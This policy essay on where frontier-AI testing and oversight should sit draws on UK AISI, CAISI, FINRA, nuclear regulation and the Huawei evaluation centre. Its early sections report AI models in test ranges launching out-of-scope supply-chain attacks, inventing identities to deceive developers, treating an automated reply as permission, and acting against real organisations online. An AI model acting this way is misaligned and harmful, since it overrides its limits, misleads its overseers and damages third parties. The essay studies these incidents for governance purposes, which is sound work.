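In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes on The Last Ones by chance about 18 percent of the time. The institute concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change the institute's estimates, so a body that tests a model only once may underestimate it.

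These reports gave success rates, how much computing the model used and the shortcomings of the tests. They contained no working attack, and because the networks were invented, they exposed no real company's flaws. This level of disclosure is roughly the public tier of the scheme that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

The institute's September report on GPT-6 Astra was more awkward for the developer. Before the public release, the institute had tested the model in a simulation with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. Astra completed supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra invented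 identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. The institute cautioned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks. The American framework measures how well a model can hack, while this test measured whether a model would hack things that nobody had told it to, which is arguably more urgent to know after the summer's break-ins.

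The institute has also published its own mistakes. On 28 July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this activity. In October the institute published an account of its new security measures and an investigation into why the model had acted this way. The incident counts against the institute's competence, but its decision to publish something so damaging suggests that it isn't trying to hide its failures.

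The clearest case came on 1 December, when the institute and the NCSC both published on the same test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

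Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's many caveats. For example, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old systems they cannot patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Here the security connection made the publication more useful, because readers learned of the danger and how to respond to it on the same day.

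The British institute shows that a body with close security ties can still publish findings, but outsiders don't know what it has withheld. It also mostly tests American products, so a damaging report rarely embarrasses a British company or the ministers who promote it. CAISI would upset its own government much more by publishing the same findings.

### What Britain's institute cannot protect

The main weakness of the British arrangement is that others can take away the institute's access and its independence. In September 2026, press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute confirmed in a published letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models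 again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, however, states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access.

There is no evidence that Washington was punishing the institute for its reports. A British statute could bind companies that want to sell in Britain, but it would only partly solve the problem because American export controls could forbid those companies to comply.

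Ministers also have a good deal of influence over what the institute says in public. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in late November that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and might not work on much more capable systems. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, but a prime minister who disliked it could have kept it private. The institute will also publish details of new international standards, which Burnham wants to discuss with other G20 governments, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If the standards become a prime minister's signature policy, the institute will find it harder to report that they don't work.

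### An independent regulator

The strongest case for a regulator is that a statute can settle in advance what companies must hand over and what the regulator must publish, so neither a company nor a new minister can change the terms alone. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared four ways to make companies protect their models from theft and misuse. It rated a compulsory scheme highest for security and compliance and worst for the burden on industry. A new institute in the Commerce Department would run the compulsory scheme, with inspections, its own hacking tests of companies' defences, protection for whistleblowers and the power to suspend a company's operations.

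These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on interviews and seven older American schemes, and they cover how well companies guard their models, not what the models can do. Still, the study identifies four things a scheme needs: capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to check compliance, and penalties. CAISI and UK AISI have some capable leadership but almost no penalties.

ControlAI proposes a regulator outside the Commerce Department. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Companies would need one licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, another to run a data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a third to build a product on a licensed model.

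The data-centre threshold is low. A centre exactly at the limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to carry out the 10²⁵ operations for which its owner would need a training licence. About a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 would reach the threshold. The regulator would therefore have to license many universities and small cloud companies that could not realistically train a frontier model.

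Licensing training would give a government the earliest view of a model, since a company would have to apply before training it. But the regulator would be responsible for every delay. If its testers were unsure about a model, they would face pressure to approve it from a company losing money each day, from investors and from politicians worried about China. A regulator without licensing power could still inspect models, demand reports, publish its findings and ask a court to stop a release. It would learn less before training, but its testers could admit uncertainty without automatically blocking a product.

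A middle course is to separate testing from licensing. Zelikow and colleagues argue that evaluators should describe a model's risks but are "not the right people" to weigh them against its benefits, which is a job for democratic government. The main weakness of any independent regulator is that it starts without threat intelligence and has to persuade the security agencies to share theirs. American nuclear regulation, by contrast, began with one agency holding all the secrets and powers.

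### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the Second World War, the US Army backed a bill that would have given military officers a large share of control over atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. In August 1946 President Truman signed an act that put five civilian commissioners in charge instead, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's laboratories and factories the following January.

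The Atomic Energy Commission had civilian leaders, but its main job was to produce weapons, and the American stockpile grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to more than 1,000 in 1953. In 1954, Congress let private companies own reactors and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The commission was now making bombs, promoting reactors and judging whether the reactors were safe, and it kept the habits of secrecy it had formed in its weapons work.

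The commission's other jobs repeatedly interfered with its safety work. Thousands of sheep died in Utah and Nevada after nuclear tests in 1953, and the commission, which wanted to keep testing, denied that fallout was the cause. Ranchers sued and lost in 1956. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them concluded that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

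The commission treated reactors similarly. In 1956 its own committee of outside scientists doubted there was enough evidence that a new type of reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and kept the committee's report from the public. Congress responded by requiring the committee to publish its reports on reactor applications. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt. Around the same time, the commission's researchers estimated that the worst possible reactor accident could kill up to 45,000 people, about 13 times the figure in the study it published in 1957. The commission did not release the new estimate until 1973.

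In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission made a modest reform by putting its regulatory staff under a separate director, but he still answered to the same commissioners, who continued to promote nuclear power. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's specialists doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. By then the commission had lost the confidence of many scientists and members of Congress, and Congress abolished it in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over weapons and research. The oil crisis also contributed to the split, because the White House wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing new sources of energy.

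### What the split cured

After the split, the people who licensed reactors no longer had to promote them. They also no longer made weapons, so they had much less reason to keep their work secret.

Moving nuclear safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not make the regulators good at the job. Most of the new commission's staff came from the old one. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the problem and cut off the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after the same kind of valve failed, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Nobody had clearly warned them about the Ohio incident. A presidential inquiry found that the new commission was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected wider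 safety questions. An AI licensing body could easily do the same by concentrating on the next release while a company uses a riskier model internally.

The split also did not extend to the secret part of the system, the weapons factories. They stayed with the agency that ran them and continued largely to regulate themselves. By the late 1980s they had badly contaminated several sites, and in 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado. Congress had created an outside safety board for weapons plants in 1988, but allowed it only to make recommendations.

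Some people think the split overcorrected, leaving a regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity that reactors produce. After 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not authorise construction of a new power reactor until 2012. High costs and weak demand were major causes, but the complaint has had political consequences.

### The Commission since 2025

By law, the president can remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without citing any of these grounds. That year the Supreme Court let Trump's dismissals at other independent agencies take effect while the lawsuits over them continued. Similar protection for the members of an AI oversight body might therefore not hold.

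The White House has also gained influence over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. An order of February 2025 required independent agencies to submit their important regulations to the White House for review. Another, in May, required the commission to rewrite its rules, decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and create a faster route for designs that the Defense or Energy Department had already tested. The administration sees these changes as a way to correct excessive caution, and deadlines alone need not make reactors less safe. But the faster route relies considerably on the judgment of two departments that want the reactors built, which is close to the arrangement Congress tried to end in 1974.

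Statutory independence did make the political pressure easier to see. Hanson announced his own dismissal, and anyone could compare it with the law. Outsiders learned from unnamed sources that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, and there was no law to compare that order with.

### The four homes compared

The scores below are judgments on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The first three columns describe each body as it was in December 2026. The fourth assumes that a legislature gives a new regulator the power to inspect models and compel reports. Some of the scores depend more on the law than on where the body sits. Congress could raise CAISI's score for publishing by requiring it to publish, without moving it out of NIST. UK AISI scores best of the existing bodies, and would score better still if Parliament gave it a legal right to test models and publish its findings, even without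 the power to license them.

| | Intelligence agency (NSA) | Standards agency (CAISI) | Ministry institute (UK AISI) | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early sight of capabilities** | 3: companies face pressure to submit models, but the review is voluntary and short | 3: it tests some unreleased models, but companies may refuse | 3: it tests successive versions before release, but lost access to at least one model in 2026 | 4: it can demand models; 5 if companies need a licence to train them |
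| **Access to threat intelligence** | 5: it collects the intelligence itself | 3: partner agencies help, but choose what to share | 4: the NCSC, part of GCHQ, helps to design its tests | 2: it has to build these relationships from nothing |
| **Freedom to publish** | 1: its tests and threshold are secret | 2: it still reports on Chinese models, but officials stopped its reports on American ones | 4: it publishes damaging results and its own mistakes, but ministers could stop it | 4: a statute can require publication, except of classified details |
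| **Breadth of risks covered** | 1: its review covers only hacking | 2: it concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks | 4: it adds loss of control and persuasion, but not discrimination | 3: a statute could cover anything, but current proposals concentrate on catastrophes |
| **Protection from political direction** | 2: it has established procedures, but its director answers to the defence secretary and the president | 1: it has no statute, and the White House has intervened directly | 2: a minister narrowed its remit in a speech | 3: fixed terms and legal duties help, but did not save Hanson |

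## Oversight bodies paid for by industry

Testing frontier models is expensive because it takes a lot of computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. CAISI has little money for either, while the companies could easily pay more. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed that they fund a new oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire quickly and would not need Congress to approve its budget, but it would judge the companies that pay its staff.

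### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by fees from its more than 3,000 member firms. It licenses brokers, writes and enforces rules for them, watches daily trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its power comes from a federal law that bars almost all brokerages from dealing with the public unless they join, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's findings can't stop paying without giving up its business.

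FINRA examines every member at least once every four years, and the riskier ones more often. Examiners can demand a firm's records and question its staff. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm or broker. A FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry usually hear a disputed case. The losing side can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court.

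The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it found that a private body probably cannot hold that much government power by itself. A private AI body that tried to keep a model off the market would presumably need similar government review.

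FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, and the public governors cannot have significant business ties to brokers. The industry governors cannot outvote them, but the public governors may still come to share the industry's views. Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that FINRA was no longer a real self-regulator and had become something like a government agency, but without an agency's duties of openness. For instance, the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover it.

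### FINRA's record

FINRA collects a great deal of information but punishes rather lightly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

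The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. The study was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. FINRA and the firms could see the misconduct but responded poorly to it.

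Brokers can also ask an arbitrator to erase a complaint from the public record. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that most such requests succeeded, and that brokers who had erased a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The requests succeeded in large part because customers who had already settled had little reason to attend the hearing, so the arbitrator often heard only the broker's side. FINRA tightened the rules in 2023.

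Industry funding doesn't explain every failure. Allen Stanford used a Texas brokerage to sell about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board later reported that at least five sources had warned staff about him between 2003 and 2005. One investigation ended partly because staff doubted that the certificates were securities, which they had the power to regulate. But the SEC, which does not depend on brokers for its money, also failed to act quickly. Its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, and the agency took 12 years to stop him. An AI body whose powers began only at a model's release could similarly drop an investigation into an unreleased model that a company uses internally.

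### The Hassabis and White House proposals

In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body under federal supervision. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of which country it came from or whether its weights were public. Less capable models would be exempt. The body would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards.

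Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kahn reports the period as at least 30 days, but in the essay, as in the June order, 30 days is the maximum. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests had met that standard. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting voluntarily, but told Kahn that the plan needed a clear and precise route to becoming compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

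The American power industry took 39 years to move from voluntary to compulsory reliability rules. Electricity companies set up a reliability council with voluntary rules in 1968, after a large blackout. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people, and investigators found that utilities had broken several of those rules. Congress authorised compulsory rules in 2005, and they took effect in 2007.

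The proposed body would also have a harder job than FINRA, which does little vetting of financial products before firms sell them, as The Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* points out. It would have very few members, too. Suppose five developers together earn $150 billion a year and fund the body's $200 million budget in proportion to revenue. Each pays about 0.13 percent of its revenue, so a developer that earns $60 billion pays $80 million, or 40 percent of the budget. If that developer can leave after a critical report, the examiners must consider the risk to their jobs before they publish one.

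Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the watchdog to have a mostly independent board and hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered the chief alternative, a federal agency that would have the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

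The White House was already considering a plan similar to Hassabis's. According to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design a regulator that would report to the SEC, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Officials had not decided who would pay or what the tests would cover.

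The SEC was an odd choice to oversee a body that would look for hacking and biological weapons. Kahn says this is because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. That claim is too strong, since Congress has given other agencies similar authority over bodies for futures traders and, after the 2003 blackout, the power grid. In any case, the SEC's authority covers the securities business, and AI models are not securities. The president could have encouraged companies to join a new body, but forcing them to join would probably have required an act of Congress.

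In August, a draft executive order to create the body circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Trump called Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg told him he disliked the idea. One person briefed on the call told Politico that Zuckerberg had asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the opposition more weight. Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each spoke to Trump, who in the end did not agree to set up the body. In July, Musk had described Hassabis's plan as thoughtful.

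The three men worried about who would run the body and whether it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The worry was reasonable, though they also had commercial reasons to object. If the largest members help write the tests, as Hassabis proposed for the early stages, they can write tests that their own models pass and rivals' models fail. FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms partly for this reason.

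The large developers then went ahead without the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month, they reportedly planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The body does not seem to have begun examining models by early December. Hassabis, who had stopped running Google's AI work in August but remained chair of DeepMind, was still calling for international standards (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

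A body without statutory backing would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but would have none of FINRA's powers. It would also be open to antitrust claims, because competitors who agree on when to release products can break antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that SEC supervision shielded stock exchanges' commission rates from such claims, but a body run by the developers would have no such supervisor. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

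### Who chooses the examiner

Credit-rating agencies are the standard example of the risk in letting companies pay the bodies that assess them. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. By the 2000s, a bank that had packaged thousands of mortgages into a bond could show its plans to several agencies and hire the one that promised the best rating. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year, according to Congress's commission on the financial crisis.

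The agencies also used poor data and assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country, so we can't tell from the crisis alone how much the payments mattered. Better evidence comes from the early 1970s, when the agencies changed whom they charged at different times. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. John Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's was stricter than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose most for bonds that were likely to bring in the highest fees or were of lower quality.

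An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues left about half of 473 factories under the usual system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show which change mattered most. Industry could still have supplied all the money, as long as no factory picked its auditor or set the fee.

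American accounting went through a similar reform. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a lot to lose by objecting, because Enron had paid it $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Accounting firms had mostly policed themselves by reviewing one another. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. The SEC appoints the board's five members, and no more than two may be certified accountants.

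Most of the board's money comes from a mandatory levy on companies listed on American stock markets, in proportion to their value. The audit firms it inspects contribute little, and nobody can withhold payment because of a bad report. The board has been willing to publish embarrassing results. It reported that in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That figure overstates how common bad audits are, because the board picks many audits that look risky, but it still shows that two decades of inspection have not made auditing reliable.

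The right to inspect seems to matter as well. Some governments used to bar American inspectors from examining auditors in their countries, which let Phillip Lamoreaux compare foreign auditors that faced inspection with those that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. China kept the inspectors out for more than a decade, partly by citing state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock markets, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits. This is decent support for Hassabis's idea of making tests a condition of selling in the United States, since China gave in to the threat of losing access to American stock markets even though it had claimed state secrecy.

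A levy does not stop companies from hiring an oversight body's staff to learn its secrets. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on its internal training exams. An AI company could similarly learn secret test questions by hiring the testers. The levy also did not protect the board from politics. Its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 after the SEC's new chairman asked her to.

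### Why secrecy is the weak point

All of these bodies need only a legal right to a company's records to examine it. A FINRA examiner who finds forged signatures can show them to a hearing panel, the SEC and a judge. An examiner who finds that an AI model can disable a make of hospital equipment may need secret information to judge how serious that is, and the written finding may itself have to be kept secret.

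Suppose an industry-funded body has 40 testers, none with a security clearance. They find that a new model can break into a certain piece of equipment only if it has the manufacturer's internal manuals. The manuals seem hard to obtain, so the testers rate the danger as moderate. The NSA knows that foreign hackers stole the manuals last year, but it can't tell the testers, so the model goes on sale with a danger rating that is too low.

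Giving some of the testers security clearances fixes the rating but gives the government power over the organisation that employs them. A private organisation can get access to American secrets only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has access, sponsors it for work that requires them. Officials, usually from the Defense Department, then investigate its managers and check its buildings. They also look for foreign influence, so the seats for allied governments that Nguyen and colleagues recommend would make approval harder. The government can later suspend the clearances, and it can insist on reading what cleared staff write before they publish it.

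If four of the 40 testers receive clearances, they can learn about the stolen manuals and change the rating to high, but they can't explain the change to the company or to most of the board. Even if the public governors outnumber the industry governors, as they do at FINRA, they may have to rely on the word of four testers whose access depends on the security agencies. A public majority protects a board's independence only when the board can see the evidence.

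Hassabis's essay partly avoids this by having federal agencies and the national laboratories help with tests related to national security. The laboratories are less worrying partners than the NSA because most belong to the Energy Department, which has its own interest in nuclear weapons but does not collect foreign communications. But the government would then run the most sensitive tests and hold the results, and the industry's money would mainly pay for the rest.

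An industry-funded body could still publish the results of hacking tests on invented networks, as UK AISI does. Tiered disclosure would help it publish ratings based on secret information, but its board members without security clearance still could not check the reasons for those ratings.

### Separating the three functions

Nguyen and colleagues would rather not give a single body all of this work. They divide it into three functions, each with its own money and organisation:

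- **Safety specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- **Shared test tools** let different evaluators run the same test and compare their results. AI companies would pay for these through an engineering group such as MLCommons, a consortium that already maintains AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluations** would go to institutions with a record of public-interest work. One possible pairing is RAND, which can do classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil and political rights.

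A company could then improve the software that runs a test without influencing the score at which a model fails. Accounting again shows why funding for specifications matters most. In 2001 the body that wrote international accounting standards asked Enron for $500,000. An email from Enron's auditor shows that an Enron executive wanted to know whether a donation would bring access to the people involved. The following year, Congress arranged for the American standard-setter to be funded by the same kind of levy as the audit regulator.

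Nguyen and colleagues would not accept such a levy on AI companies, because they want no industry money to influence the specifications. They do not identify another source large enough. Government money would expose the specifications to the same politics as CAISI, and many of the philanthropists who fund AI safety work made their fortunes in technology. A compulsory levy seems good enough if the law fixes the rate and the companies have no say in how the standard-setter spends the money.

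Separating the two institutions does less to solve the problem of secrecy. RAND has clearances because it runs research centres for the Defense Department and other agencies, which are also among its main funders. The rights organisation would probably see only the unclassified part of a joint evaluation. If the two disagreed about a model, RAND could cite evidence that its partner was not allowed to read. Still, two institutions with different loyalties are more likely to disagree in public than two departments of one body, so outsiders would at least learn of the dispute.

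Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and to state that early results are provisional. Certifying processes and monitoring suits models that change every few weeks. It also moves evaluators closer to the traditional auditor's job of checking whether a company follows its own procedures, which is the approach the White House chose.

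### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it asks each company for four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

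The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that there is no formal way to enforce the accord. A company that falsely claims to have complied might still face legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive the public and is already investigating several AI companies.

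Officials and the companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December, CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

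The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will check, so they may end up auditing standards they helped to write.

Under the accord, each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, the feature that did the most damage in credit rating. The accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can look for an auditor whose methods suit it. Because the auditor judges whether the company's controls work as intended, a company that tests carefully for the wrong dangers could pass.

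The accord involves almost no security control, because no intelligence agency picks the auditors or edits their reports. It also adds little visibility for the government, because the auditor's report goes to the company's board and none of the four layers includes sending it to officials or the public. A board that hears about a problem early may prevent an accident, but CAISI would be no better informed.

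Musk has suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate. Rivals have the skills to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. They also have a motive to exaggerate what they find, and a developer would have to show its unreleased product to the companies most interested in copying it.

### California's bills

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would in its original form let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer with a certified model would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damaged property. That defence could attract companies that would not otherwise volunteer for an inspection. It also gives them a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by a wrongly certified model may go uncompensated. The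 attorney general could withdraw approval from a bad certifier, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and rules against conflicts of interest. The register would make it harder for an auditor with a poor record to move quietly to a new client, much as FINRA's public database does for brokers. But companies would still choose their own auditors. California could change this fairly cheaply by assigning auditors from the register at random and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

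## Who checks an oversight body that works in secret

People will often accept a decision without seeing the evidence if someone they trust has seen it and was free to object. Shareholders rely on auditors in this way. For an oversight body that keeps its tests and findings secret, the trusted person could be a supervisory board member, an inspector general, a legislator or a judge. The developer can also check the body if it has a right to respond. All of these checks exist in some form in national security or business regulation, with mixed results.

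### The laboratory that Huawei paid for

In 2005 the British phone company BT agreed to buy network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Officials had known for two years that Huawei wanted the contract, but they did not raise the security risks with ministers until 2006. The officials feared that the Chinese state could use flaws in the equipment to intercept calls or disrupt the network.

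In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre's staff searched Huawei's products for flaws on behalf of the government and the phone companies. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff needed security clearances, so GCHQ could veto anyone it distrusted.

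The Intelligence and Security Committee, in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. Its members are British legislators who can read secret evidence, yet they had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre that tested Huawei's code. They found that Huawei did not begin to release all the code the testers needed until March 2012, and that two of the five phone companies with Huawei equipment did not use the centre. They wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff, or at least to audit their work, with the government helping to choose them.

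The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre that December. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he concluded that the staff should stay on Huawei's payroll, because outsiders would struggle to get full access to the company's code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, for example. But he gave GCHQ the lead in choosing senior staff, and he recommended an Oversight Board chaired by a GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy and seats for government departments and phone companies. Every year, outside auditors would check whether the centre was still independent of Huawei's headquarters.

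### What the Oversight Board published

The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated", but in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) it could give "only limited assurance" of this.

One reason was that the testers could not be sure they had inspected the right software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into the machine code that equipment runs. The testers read the source code Huawei sent them, but when they converted it, the result did not match the machine code in the products. AI testers would face the same problem if a developer sold a slightly different model from the one it submitted. They could compare digital fingerprints (short numbers that change if anyone alters a file) of the two models' weights, but the developer would have to let them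 take a fingerprint from the servers its customers use.

The 2019 report found "no material progress" (Telecoms Tech News, 2019). According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the report was the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any national government up to then. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) described flaws in broadband equipment that had forced phone companies to take "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one while doing so.

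The members, including Huawei's executive, approved these conclusions unanimously and saw no need for a confidential annex. They did not publish instructions for exploiting the flaws. The centre usually sent its technical findings to GCHQ, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, as it did in 2019, it withheld the full details from Huawei so that Britain could protect itself first.

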